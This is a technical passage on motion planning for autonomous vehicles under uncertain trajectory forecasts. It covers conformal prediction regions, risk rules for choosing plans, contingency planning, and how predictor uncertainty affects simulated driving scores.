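3. Take the score with rank (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, which is 3.4 metres. In general, the rank for K encounters and a miss rate of δ is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
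4. For each new car, draw a circle with a radius of 3.4 metres around the predicted position.

The guarantee requires the 19 old encounters and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new encounter's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds regardless of the shape of the errors or the quality of the predictor.

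The number of encounters limits the coverage the method can guarantee. A 95% region needs at least 19 encounters, and its radius here would be 12.7 metres. A 99.9% region needs at least 999. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past encounters, so coverage from a particular set can be lower. A formula in Binny and Dixit (2025), *Who Moved My Distribution?*, implies that one in ten sets of 19 encounters gives a "90%" region that contains fewer than 81% of new cars. With 1,000 encounters per set, that figure rises to about 89%.

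Average coverage does not guarantee coverage in rare, dangerous scenes. The 3.4-metre circle contains all 18 cars that went straight and meets its target, although it misses the one that turned. If 5% of cars turn, a region can reach 95% coverage by containing every car that goes straight and none that turn.

Raising the target until a single circle includes the turn gives a radius of 12.7 metres and an area of 507 m², which covers most of the junction and many places where no car goes. The distance to the nearest predicted mode is a better score. If the forecast includes a turning path that ends 2 metres from where the turning car went, the 95% radius falls to 3.4 metres, and the region becomes two circles with a total area of 73 m². This works only if the forecast still includes the turn, and keeping only the most probable modes can remove it.

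### When the planner changes the traffic

The planner can break the assumption that new encounters resemble old ones. In the earlier example, the oncoming driver turned with a probability of 0.03 if the ego vehicle kept its speed and 0.10 if it slowed down. Suppose engineers collect prediction errors while the ego vehicle keeps its speed, and the resulting 95% region leaves out all turns. If the planner then uses this region and slows down, turns alone produce a miss rate of 10%.

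*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which a new planner changes the data and the new data changes the planner. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) argues that the effect is usually small when the planner keeps generous safety margins, because considerate driving barely alters what pedestrians do. At a junction, though, slowing down can prompt the other driver to turn.

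Binny and Dixit recalibrate by collecting encounters with the current planner, computing new regions, letting the planner use them, and repeating until the regions stop changing. The process settles if each change in the regions causes a smaller change in the next round. Their argument for this assumes that the planner's behaviour varies smoothly, but a slightly larger gap can change a driver's decision from waiting to going. In simulations with two and three interacting vehicles or robots, the method raised the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

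Traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the planner. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. It uses a robust version of conformal prediction, which assumes a limit on how much the new conditions can differ from the old. If no event's probability can change by more than 0.05, a region with 95% coverage on the old data still has at least 90% on the new. Protecting against a change of that size raises the radius from 3.4 to 12.7 metres in the example with 19 encounters.

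### Adapting while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such limit, because it adjusts the region as errors arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the update

δ_new = δ_old + γ·(δ − e).

Here δ is the target miss rate, δ_old is the rate used to choose the current region, and γ is the learning rate. The value of e is 1 if that region missed and 0 otherwise. With δ and γ both 0.05, a miss lowers the rate used to choose the next region from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes that region much larger. Each hit raises the rate by 0.0025, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

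The average miss rate over time approaches the target whatever the traffic does, and with these settings it is at most 7% after 100 steps. The proof covers only forecasts one step ahead. Because the rate is an average, if a neighbour drives straight for 95 steps and turns during the next five, the regions can miss all five and still meet a 5% target. The update also reacts late, because nobody can score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

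Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At a target of 2.5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which its planner always found a valid plan. It was less cautious than two other methods, passing the frisbee at an average of 2.9 metres compared with 5.3 and 14.2. But its planner always found a valid plan in only 84% of runs, compared with 97% and 87% for the other methods. The researchers attribute the failures to the regions growing suddenly when the learning rate is too high. A car's planner would need a fallback for when it finds no valid plan.

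### Regions around Trajectron++ forecasts

In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) predicted the likely error in Trajectron++'s forecasts of each neighbour's acceleration and turning rate, using features of the model's Gaussian mixture such as the distance between its peaks. They adaptively widened or narrowed these error ranges, then calculated every position each neighbour could reach within them. To miss any of the three nearest neighbours at most 5% of the time, they set a limit of 1.7% for each, assuming that the neighbours act independently.

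The conformal method was calibrated on the first 13 seconds of each of 100 nuScenes scenes and tested on the last 5.5 seconds. The table compares its regions with those of an earlier method that uses Trajectron++'s Gaussians without conformal correction. Coverage is the share of time steps at which all three neighbours were inside their regions.

| Seconds ahead | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Area, uncorrected | Area, corrected |
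|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.6% | 96.4% | 57 m² | 39 m² |
| 1.5 | 81.6% | 96.8% | 886 m² | 462 m² |
| 3 | 90.2% | 98.5% | 4,285 m² | 3,713 m² |

The corrected regions were smaller and met the 95% target at every step. But three seconds ahead, the region still covered 3,713 m², about half a football pitch, which leaves a planner almost no room to manoeuvre at a junction.

The team also had a planner drive the last three seconds of 200 Waymo scenes while the other traffic followed its recorded motion. The ego vehicle had no collisions under either method. It covered only 54% of the distance to the human driver's final position with the corrected regions, and 49% with the uncorrected method. With no collisions in 200 runs, the test cannot show which method is safer, or rule out a collision rate of about 1%.

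### Calibrating on the dangerous cases

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) deals more directly with rare danger by calibrating only on unsafe encounters. The system warns a driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. An encounter is unsafe if the true distance, weighted so that vehicles ahead count as closer than those to the side, falls below a threshold. For each unsafe encounter in the calibration data, the method records the distance Trajectron++ predicted. It warns about a new encounter unless the predicted distance is larger than nearly all of these.

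The system misses at most δ + 1/(n + 1) of unsafe situations, where n is the number of recorded unsafe encounters and δ is a chosen rate. With 59 encounters and a δ of 0.05, the limit is 6.7%. The calculation uses only unsafe encounters, so the limit holds even if they are rarer on the road than in the recordings.

Luo and colleagues used only one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene are related. That left 50 to 70 unsafe examples in nuScenes and about 50 in a larger Lyft dataset. Over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within the limit and within 1 or 2 percentage points of δ. On nuScenes, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe encounters.

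The limit on misses holds even if the predictor is useless, though the system then warns almost all the time. In a separate test on robotic grasping, Luo and colleagues replaced the predicted score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

The guarantee from Luo and colleagues covers unsafe encounters as a group, not each kind of danger. If 5% of unsafe encounters involve a car turning across the ego lane, a system with a 5% miss rate can miss all of them. Calibrating on turns alone would fix this, but a 5% limit needs at least 20 dangerous turns, and the nuScenes calibration data has only 50 to 70 unsafe examples in total. Luo and colleagues also warn that misses may be correlated. This matters little to a driver who rarely meets danger, but a company with a large fleet could see many failures at once.

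## Choosing a plan from uncertain forecasts

A planner has to weigh each candidate plan's collision risk against progress. In the junction example, plan A (keep speed) has a risk of 0.0202 and plan B (ease off) has a risk of 0.0012. Suppose plan B delays the car by 2 seconds, and a third plan, C, removes the risk by stopping before the junction until the oncoming car has passed, which delays the car by 6 seconds.

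The table shows which plan each of eight rules picks from the same forecast. Rules with a limit pick the fastest plan that meets it. The two cost rules count a collision as 1,000 seconds of delay.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the most likely mode at most 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0 | A |
| Collision risk at most 5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0 | A |
| Collision risk at most 1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0 | B |
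| Lowest expected cost | 20.2 s | 3.2 s | 6 s | B |
| Lowest average over the worst 5% | 404 s | 26 s | 6 s | C |
| Risk at most 5% in every mode | 40% | 2% | 0 | B |
| Risk at most 1% in every mode | 40% | 2% | 0 | C |
| No collision in any possible case | Possible | Possible | Impossible | C |

### How the rules use the mode probabilities

The expected cost is the delay plus the collision risk times a collision penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 seconds, plan A's expected cost is 1,000 × 0.0202 = 20.2 seconds. The rule picks plan A if the penalty is below about 105 seconds and plan C if it is above about 3,360 seconds. An hour's delay is a very low penalty for a crash, so a realistic penalty would make the car stop for every oncoming vehicle with a 5% chance of turning. Engineers often set this penalty by hand, as Shao and colleagues do. A hand-tuned penalty can also compensate for errors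 in the risk estimate, so it may no longer suit the planner once someone replaces the predictor.

A chance constraint, which limits the collision probability, does not require a numerical penalty for collisions, but a small change in the forecast can change which plans it allows. Plan A breaks the 1% limit only if the turn has a probability above 0.0245. If the predicted probability fluctuates between 0.02 and 0.03 from one cycle to the next, the planner switches between keeping speed and easing off. The constraint also treats a 0.9% risk the same as zero risk, because both are below the limit.

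The limit also has to cover the right period. *RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2025), a planner from Delft University of Technology, compares the limit with the highest risk at any single time step. In the earlier example, where the turning car could hit the vehicle following plan A at four successive steps, the highest single-step risk was 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, about half the risk over the whole horizon. RACP's risk value also includes a severity term and a discount for later steps, so its 5% limit does not mean a 5% chance of a crash.

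If a collision counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the tail average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.40 for plan A and 0.024 for plan B. These are the collision risks multiplied by 20, so the tail average ranks the two plans as the risks do. It cannot rank plans with risks above 5%, because they all score 1. With a fixed delay added, it acts like an expected cost with a collision penalty 20 times as high, which is why it picks plan C in the table. It adds new information only when outcomes differ in severity, because it then concentrates on the worst crashes. RAP trains a predictor to produce dangerous futures more often, which makes it possible to estimate this average from few samples.

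A limit on collision risk within every mode ignores the mode probabilities, so errors in those probabilities don't affect which plans pass. Plan A fails because it has a 40% chance of collision if the car turns, whether the turn has a probability of 0.05 or 0.005. However, one implausible path can block a plan. Predictors with 64 modes produce many low-probability paths, which are the most likely to leave the lane.

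The worst-case rule needs a boundary, because a Gaussian distribution extends infinitely and some part of it always overlaps the ego vehicle. Engineers can cut the distribution off at a few standard deviations or use a conformal region. The rule then treats every position inside the boundary as if it were certain, so the choice of plan depends on the boundary instead of the probabilities. If mode selection has already removed the turn from the forecast, all eight rules pick plan A.

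Shao and colleagues compared three of these ideas in the CommonRoad simulator, on about 400 test scenarios of motorways, intersections and T-junctions. Their planner's cost function includes a risk term, calculated from all modes weighted by probability, from the most likely mode, or from the mode with the highest risk. The table gives the share of scenarios that ended in a collision.

| Risk term | Trajectron++ forecasts | Their own network's forecasts |
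|---|---|---|
| All modes, weighted | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Most likely mode | 25.8% | 14.3% |
| Highest-risk mode | 19.5% | 12.5% |

Using the highest-risk mode gave the fewest collisions with both predictors, and average speeds under the three risk terms differed by about 2% or less. For the paper's own network, the gap between 14.1% and 12.5% is only about six collisions. The highest-risk mode also gives a larger risk value than the weighted average, 0.4 instead of 0.02 for plan A, so risk has more effect on the choice of plan when the other weights are unchanged. Multiplying the weighted average by a larger weight might have worked as well.

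The choice of predictor mattered more than the choice of rule. Trajectron++ with the weighted rule barely improved on a constant-velocity forecast, which led to collisions in 26.0% of scenarios. The closest path from Trajectron++ was more accurate than the other network's, with an average error of 0.69 compared with 0.75. But the probability-weighted average error over all of Trajectron++'s modes was 1.30, compared with 0.83 for the other network, and this error affects a planner that uses every mode.

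### Freezing

A planner freezes when every plan that makes progress exceeds the risk limit. With a 1% limit in every mode, only plan C remains at the junction. If oncoming traffic is continuous, each new car has its own turning mode, so the ego vehicle never goes. Robotics researchers call this the frozen robot problem. Mustafa and colleagues trace it to methods that guard against every possible movement in a crowded space.

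Probability limits reduce the problem but don't remove it, because risks from several neighbours add up. With nine oncoming cars like the one in the example, plan B's summed risk is 0.0107, so it also fails a 1% limit. Wide forecasts have the same effect. The conformal regions around Trajectron++ forecasts covered half a football pitch after three seconds, and almost no plan would avoid regions that large.

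When no candidate plan meets the risk limit, Mustafa and colleagues' planner takes the lowest-risk plan that the vehicle can physically drive. That plan exceeds the limit, so the limit guarantees nothing in the scenes where it matters most. A car halfway across a junction may be safer clearing it than stopping, so Shao and colleagues add 16 emergency candidates to their 225 ordinary ones, some with maximum braking and some with maximum acceleration.

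### Contingency planning

The rules so far judge a single path over the whole horizon, as if the ego vehicle could not change its mind. Contingency planning drops that restriction. The planner looks for a shared first part, which must be acceptable whatever the neighbour does, and a separate continuation, or branch, for each mode. It minimises

J(shared part) + p₁·J(branch 1) + … + p_K·J(branch K),

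where J is the cost of a piece of the plan and p_k is the probability of mode k. The shared part must meet the risk limit with all modes taken into account, but branch k has to meet it only under mode k. The moment when the branches part is the branching time, t_b.

At the junction, one branch continues at the same speed and the other stops. If the oncoming driver's intention becomes clear in time, the ego vehicle is not delayed in 95% of cases and is delayed 6 seconds in the other 5%. The expected delay is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for plan B.

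The branching time decides whether this is possible. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres before the area where the paths cross, and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for the shared part and must still be able to stop afterwards, it needs

10·t_b + 12.5 metres.

For a branching time of 1 second, that is 22.5 metres, so the car can keep its speed for now. For 2.4 seconds, it is 36.5 metres, which is more than the car has available, so the car must slow down at once, as it would with a single plan.

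A short branching time is safe only if the planner can identify the neighbour's intention that quickly. Mustafa and colleagues' planner infers the intention with Bayes' rule. It multiplies its current belief in each mode by the probability density that the mode gives to the neighbour's newly observed position, then rescales the results to sum to one.

In the Trajectron++ example, a car that starts turning immediately at 6 m/s has moved 0.37 metres sideways after half a second and 1.47 metres after one second. Observing the car at the centre of the turning path raises the estimated probability of a turn from 0.05 to only 0.10 after half a second, but to 0.99 after one second. This calculation assumes that the ego vehicle's sensors measure position with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and that both modes have the sideways spread calculated earlier for the straight mode.

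A branching time of 1 second therefore suits this car. With a branching time of 0.2 seconds, the planner would hold its speed until 14.5 metres before the crossing area. If the oncoming car began to turn at that moment, the ego vehicle would travel another 10 metres before the planner could confirm the turn. It would then need to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve.

The benefit also depends on when the oncoming driver reveals the intention. If the oncoming car gives no sign during the next 0.75 seconds, the ego vehicle reaches the 22.5-metre point and has to start slowing anyway, having gained almost nothing. It must then brake harder than if it had eased off at the start. If the oncoming car always turned at the last moment, contingency planning would be no faster than a single cautious plan.

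The planner replans several times a second, so the car never commits to a branch in advance. The branches allow a less cautious first action because they establish that an escape maneuver is available.

### What the Delft planner and CogDrive achieved

RACP, short for risk-aware contingency planning, generates many candidates for the shared part of the plan and discards those above the risk limit. From the end of each remaining candidate, it generates continuations for every mode, discards those too risky under that mode, and keeps the lowest-cost one. It then picks the shared part and continuations with the lowest total cost. With several neighbours, it considers every combination of their intentions and multiplies the beliefs. It starts with equal beliefs in all modes and updates them from observations, because Mustafa and colleagues consider predictors' mode probabilities usually poor.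 At the junction, this would give the turn an initial probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05, making the ego vehicle more cautious at first.

The preprint *RACP* (2024) compares its planner with three others in simulated junctions with two other vehicles. Each setting had 100 runs, a 5-second horizon and a branching time of 2.4 seconds.

| Planner | Distance, T-junction | Closest gap, T-junction | Hardest acceleration or braking, T-junction | Distance, intersection |
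|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency, updated beliefs | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 2.9 m/s² | 40.7 m |
| Contingency, predictor's probabilities | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 3.0 m/s² | 37.7 m |
| One plan for all modes | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 1.2 m/s² | 29.2 m |
| Most likely mode only | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 1.4 m/s² | 42.3 m |

Contingency planning covered 10% more distance than a single plan for all modes at the T-junction and 39% more at the intersection. But it also passed closer to other vehicles and accelerated or braked more than twice as hard, as the stopping calculation suggests it would. The planner that used only the most likely mode was the only one to collide, with collision rates of 3.94% and 3.47%. Since 100 runs can only give whole percentages, these rates probably measure something else, such as the share of time steps in contact.

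A planner with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so the test does not show that the three other planners are equally safe. The test also makes all of them look safer, because its forecast always includes the manoeuvre that a vehicle goes on to make, which Trajectron++ or another learned predictor can miss. The simulation builds the forecast by planning a path for each vehicle towards each possible lane and then placing a Gaussian around each path.

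The results agree with the calculation about branching times. When the T-junction test used a branching time of 2 seconds or less, the planner sometimes found no plan within its 5% limit and used the least risky one instead. Longer branching times brought its speed closer to that of a single plan. A planner given, in hindsight, the time when the intentions became clear covered 91.7 metres, hardly more than the 91.3 metres covered with a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds. Two methods that estimated the branching time while driving covered only 89.9 and 88.8 metres. A fixed value worked well in this test, where every run used the same junction, but one value might not suit both a slow junction and a motorway. The planner took 175 ms on average in unoptimised code, longer than the 100 ms cycle of many planners.

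*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines a new predictor with a similar planner. The shared part of the plan, called the root trajectory, must avoid collisions in every mode and last longer than one replanning cycle, so the car replans before reaching its end. Unlike RACP, CogDrive gives every branch the same weight in the optimisation. It uses mode probabilities only to average the ego vehicle's predicted paths into a first guess for the optimiser. That guess can suffer from mode averaging, since halfway between going and waiting may mean stopping in the junction. Several perturbed copies of the guess give the optimiser other starting points.

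The evidence for CogDrive's predictor is stronger than the evidence for its planner. On Argoverse 2, the best of its six predicted paths ended an average of 1.209 metres from the true endpoint, compared with 1.232 metres for the best older model in the comparison. Huang and colleagues describe one closed-loop junction scenario in detail. The ego vehicle slowed at 0.9 m/s² while its prediction for an oncoming car was uncertain, then accelerated at 0.7 m/s² once it inferred that the car was yielding. The other traffic followed its recorded motion, so the oncoming car was not responding to the simulated ego vehicle. The paper gives no collision rate, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

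### Planners built on the Trajectron family

Several planners come from the research groups behind Trajectron++, but not all of them use its forecasts. Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, do. Their planner steers a small robot through pedestrians, draws 30 future paths per person from Trajectron++, and replans every 0.1 seconds. It minimises the entropic risk of the total cost J,

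(1/σ) · log E[exp(σJ)],

where E is the average over futures. When σ is small, this is close to the average cost plus σ/2 times its variance. As σ grows, it moves towards the worst case.

Suppose a collision at the junction has a cost of 10 and easing off has a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.20 for plan A and 1.01 for plan B, so a planner that minimises average cost keeps its speed. With σ = 1, the entropic risk is 6.1 for plan A and 4.3 for plan B, so a planner that minimises entropic risk eases off. But entropic risk can only give extra weight to collisions that appear in the sample. With 30 draws, there is a 54% chance that none of them includes a collision under plan A. If the cost counts only collisions, the estimated risk of plan A is then zero for any σ.

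The first tests replayed recorded pedestrians, up to 54 at once, who did not react to the robot. Raising σ from 0 to 1 cut the variation in the robot's closest distance to a person by 11% to 24% across three locations. At the most crowded location, the extra caution made the robot freeze, and it could no longer approach its goal. In a simpler simulated crossing, a higher σ made the robot more likely to yield to a pedestrian, while changing the collision cost affected only how close it passed.

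*MATS* comes from the same group but uses its own predictor, which forecasts linear equations of motion. Its planner prepares a branch for each of the three most probable modes over 6.25 seconds, with the first second shared. The branches have equal weight, so the turn gets a weight of one third instead of 5% if it is among the three, and is ignored if it ranks fourth, as in the Trajectron++ example. Each mode describes the whole scene, so the number of branches does not grow with the number of neighbours. Forecasting and planning for 24 road users took about 250 ms on a laptop processor. The demonstration used an intersection from nuScenes and did not measure collisions.

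Other work can use any predictor that outputs a Gaussian mixture, as Trajectron++ does. *Safe and risk-aware trajectory planning under Gaussian Mixture Model environmental uncertainty* (Ren, 2022) turns both chance constraints and tail-average constraints into efficiently solvable optimisation problems. One version assumes that the mean and covariance of each mode are known exactly. Another estimates them from samples and adds a margin for the estimation error, so that the chance constraint still holds with a stated probability. Neither version protects against errors in the forecast itself. *Risk Aware Planning and Probabilistic Prediction for Autonomous Systems under Uncertain Environments* (Han, 2023) extends planning with a bounded collision probability to non-Gaussian forecasts, using moments such as the mean and variance.

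None of these planners guarantees safety if the forecast is wrong, and *MATS* suggests adding a reachability-based controller underneath. This controller computes in advance the states from which the ego vehicle could no longer avoid a collision if its neighbour took the worst physically possible action. It overrides the planner only when the car comes close to one of those states.

This filter ignores mode probabilities, so it still works when the predictor omits the turn. But it needs its own limits on how a neighbour can move. If any oncoming car may turn at any moment, the filter in the example brakes 12.5 metres before the crossing area for every one, as the worst-case rule does, but later and harder. The amount of computation also grows very quickly with the number of vehicles. Mustafa and colleagues note that methods which use this calculation to set the branching time can barely handle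 more than one neighbour.

### When neighbours react to the ego vehicle

A planner can freeze if its forecast leaves out the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers. When a driver signals and edges towards a gap in a queue of traffic, someone often slows down to let the car in. If the forecast assumes every car will continue as though the ego vehicle were absent, the predicted gap never opens and merging always looks too risky.

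Nishimura and colleagues tested this with a real robot and five people in a room, running each setting five times. When the forecasts ignored the robot's plan, the robot was either too cautious or unsafe, depending on σ. When Trajectron++ took the robot's candidate plans as input, the robot had no collisions and performed better overall. Five runs are too few to measure a collision rate, but the results fit the argument for conditioning forecasts on the robot's plan.

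A planner that relies too heavily on other drivers' predicted reactions can force its way in front of them. If a forecast conditioned on the ego vehicle's plan lowers the probability of the turn to 0.02 under plan A, the risk of plan A is 0.0082. This is within a 1% limit that the plan would exceed if the probability of the turn were 0.05. The planner has lowered its estimated risk by driving more assertively, and the estimate is right only if the other driver sees the ego vehicle and gives way.

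In the overtaking test in *RACP*, the simulated driver in the next lane was less likely to choose an action that would lead to a collision with the ego vehicle. RACP and an older planner both used this reaction. The older planner, which minimises average cost over a tree of branches, braked in the middle of its lane change and relied on the other driver to yield. RACP moved towards the lane, returned when no plan met its limit, and tried again once its estimated probability that the other car would change lanes had dropped. The other driver then slowed and let it in. The forecast and the simulated driver apparently followed the same rule, so the test cannot show what happens when a real driver does not cooperate.

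One compromise is to compare the costs of plans using the reactive forecast, but check the risk limit using the forecast that ignores the ego vehicle. Plan A would then fail the 1% limit even if the predictor expected the other driver to wait. This stops the planner from meeting the limit by pushing in and counting on others to yield, but it again rules out merges that depend on someone making room. For those merges, it is better to give the plans a shared first part that edges forward and can still be abandoned, so the planner can observe the other driver's reaction before relying on it.

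Other drivers can only react sensibly to the ego vehicle if they can predict what it will do. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, account for this in a planner that minimises expected crash severity plus a penalty for slow progress. The planner calculates one risk from the ego vehicle's perspective and another from each neighbour's. The second risk is larger when the neighbour is unsure what the ego vehicle will do. In one merge, the ego vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they could not.

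Across 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average of the ego vehicle's and its neighbours' risks, instead of the ego vehicle's alone, lowered the risk cost per neighbour by 8% to 22% and raised the ego vehicle's by 7% to 9%. These figures are the planner's estimates, not collision counts. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the neighbours' uncertainty by hand, and the neighbours did not react, so the benefit of being predictable remains an assumption of the model.

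### Dropping the separate risk estimate

End-to-end systems can leave out the forecast, the risk calculation and the decision rule. The argument for this is that the separate steps can fail in many ways. An object list may omit the turn signal or the angle of the front wheels, which are among the best signs that a car is about to turn. Mode selection can then discard the predicted turn, the risk calculation can count one collision several times, and a hand-set collision penalty can hide both errors. A network trained to map sensor data to a path can use the turn signal directly, and it learns how traffic responds from recordings instead of from a reaction model. Waymo found that simulated driving improved steadily with more computation, which suggests that large learned models will keep getting better at this.

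The main objection is that such a system gives engineers no probability to check. With a separate forecast, they can compare a predicted turn probability of 0.05 with how often cars turn, but a path that keeps its speed through the junction could mean either that the network treated a turn as unlikely or that it failed to account for one. A system trained to imitate human drivers also learns little about rare dangers, because the recordings contain few of them. Nishimura and colleagues note that their separate planner lets them change how cautious the robot is by changing σ while it runs, whereas a learned policy would need retraining. Huang and colleagues argue that end-to-end methods depend on accurate simulated sensors and realistic simulated drivers, which limits how well they handle several possible futures and carry over to real roads. That objection applies mainly to systems trained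 in simulation, and it weakens as companies train on large amounts of real driving.

A separate predictor can still check any path that an end-to-end network proposes. If that predictor gives the turn a probability of 0.05, a 1% limit would reject a proposal to keep speed, and the car would switch to a fallback plan. The check restores a probability that engineers can calibrate, but it also brings back the separate predictor's errors, which could block a good path because of a turn that the network had correctly ruled out from the other car's signals.

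## What predictor uncertainty does to collisions in driving tests

Researchers can test whether a forecast's uncertainty affects driving by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the predictor. Shah and colleagues did this in closed loop with Trajectron++, its extension HAICU and a constant-velocity forecast. HAICU scored highest, but the experiment did not measure a collision rate, and HAICU's lead may come more from the size of its uncertainty clouds than from their calibration. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence on collisions. Their collision rate fell from 20.6% to 7.8% as their planner took more kinds of uncertainty into account.

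### One planner, three predictors

HAICU uses the same backbone network as Trajectron++ but also receives the detector's class probabilities, such as 0.7 for a cyclist and 0.3 for a pedestrian. Shah and colleagues trained both on PUP, a driving dataset that, unlike most, includes these raw probabilities.

Their planner optimises a separate ego path for each mode, and all the paths share the first control input. For each neighbour, mode and time step, the path must satisfy

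dist( Σ^(−1/2)·(x − μ), Σ^(−1/2)·R ) ≥ √β.

Here x is the planned ego position, μ and Σ are the centre and covariance of the neighbour's cloud, and R is the rectangle of relative positions in which the two vehicles overlap. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) measures distances in standard deviations. β satisfies p = 1 − exp(−β/2), where p is the chosen probability that the neighbour's centre lies inside an ellipse around μ. For a p of 99%, √β is 3.03.

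This constraint limits the risk from one neighbour at one time step, not the risk of the whole plan. With five neighbours and ten steps, the planner makes 50 such checks in each mode. If each check allows a 1% risk, the risk of the whole plan is only guaranteed to be at most 50%. With the true limit of 0.12% per check calculated earlier, this upper bound is about 6%.

The constraint applies within every mode, so it ignores the mode probabilities, which affect only how closely the planner follows its reference path. The experiment therefore tests the position and width of the predicted clouds but hardly tests the mode probabilities.

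Two simplifications weaken the constraint further. The planner treats all vehicles as if they pointed in the same direction. For a car crossing at right angles, the overlap region should extend 3.5 metres each way from the ego vehicle's centre, but the planner extends it 5 metres lengthways and only 2 metres sideways. In the 8-second test, the planner checks for collisions every 0.8 seconds, which is long enough for two approaching cars to pass through each other between checks.

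Shah and colleagues ran the nuPlan challenge scenarios with reactive traffic, planning 3 or 8 seconds ahead. The ± figures are standard errors. Time to collision is how long the ego vehicle would take to hit something if everything kept its current velocity, and progress is measured relative to the human driver's.

| | Constant velocity | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, 3 s | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
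| Driving score, 8 s | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 1.69 ± 0.75 s | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 1.19 ± 0.40 s |
| Progress, 8 s | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 |
| Calibration error, 8 s | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 s | 1,720 | 1.95 | 3.29 |
| Average error of best path, 8 s | 3.87 m | 5.70 m | 4.71 m |

At 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its lead over constant velocity, 0.07, is only about one standard error. All the leads at 3 seconds are small compared with their errors, as is the difference in time to collision between HAICU and constant velocity. The driving score reflects collisions indirectly. nuPlan usually gives a scenario a score of zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, but the score also depends on progress, comfort and speed limits.

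### Better calibration or smaller clouds?

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's lead to better-calibrated forecasts, but the calibration errors they report on nuPlan do not support this explanation. The error was the same for both networks at 8 seconds, and at 3 seconds it was slightly worse for HAICU (0.19) than for Trajectron++ (0.17). HAICU did have a better negative log-likelihood, but that score does not predict driving performance here either. Constant velocity had by far the worst value, 1,720, because its predictions had a fixed variance of 0.02 m², and it still drove better than Trajectron++.

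The lead is also not evidence that class probabilities help a planner, because the nuPlan data has none and HAICU could not use its extra input. Both networks were forecasting traffic from a different dataset than the one they were trained on.

A simpler explanation is that HAICU's clouds are smaller. At 8 seconds, the average entropy of the predicted Gaussians, a measure of their spread, was 4.61 for Trajectron++ and 2.74 for HAICU, so Trajectron++'s clouds typically covered about e^1.87 = 6.5 times the area of HAICU's. If the clouds were round, their standard deviations would be about 2.4 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.95 metres for HAICU. With a p of 99%, the planner would have to stay 7.4 metres outside the overlap region for Trajectron++ and 2.9 metres for HAICU.

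An oncoming car in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, is only 1.5 metres outside the overlap region. Real clouds are usually longer than they are wide, but clouds of this size would often make the planner slow down or swerve for ordinary oncoming traffic. Trajectron++ would cause this far more often, which is consistent with its low progress.

Shah and colleagues also tested the effect of cloud size directly by multiplying every covariance by a factor before passing it to the planner. The table gives the driving scores, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.06.

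| Covariance multiplied by | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Scores fell for both predictors as the clouds grew. Shah and colleagues call Trajectron++'s response erratic and attribute it to poor calibration. Its progress and time to collision did change erratically, but its driving score fell about as steadily as HAICU's.

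Multiplying HAICU's covariances by 5 brings its clouds close to the size of the unscaled Trajectron++ clouds. HAICU then scores 0.64 and Trajectron++ 0.56, a lead of 0.08, compared with 0.17 when neither is scaled. Cloud size therefore seems to account for about half of HAICU's lead, and the remaining lead is about one standard error. This comparison assumes that the scaling test used the 8-second horizon, which the paper does not state.

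Unscaled HAICU scored 0.79 in the main comparison but 0.73 in the scaling test, and the paper does not explain the gap. A different horizon is unlikely to explain it, because unscaled Trajectron++ scored almost the same in the 8-second comparison (0.55) and the scaling test (0.56). If the gap is ordinary variation between runs, that variation is nearly as large as HAICU's lead over constant velocity.

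### Collision rates as a planner accounts for more uncertainty

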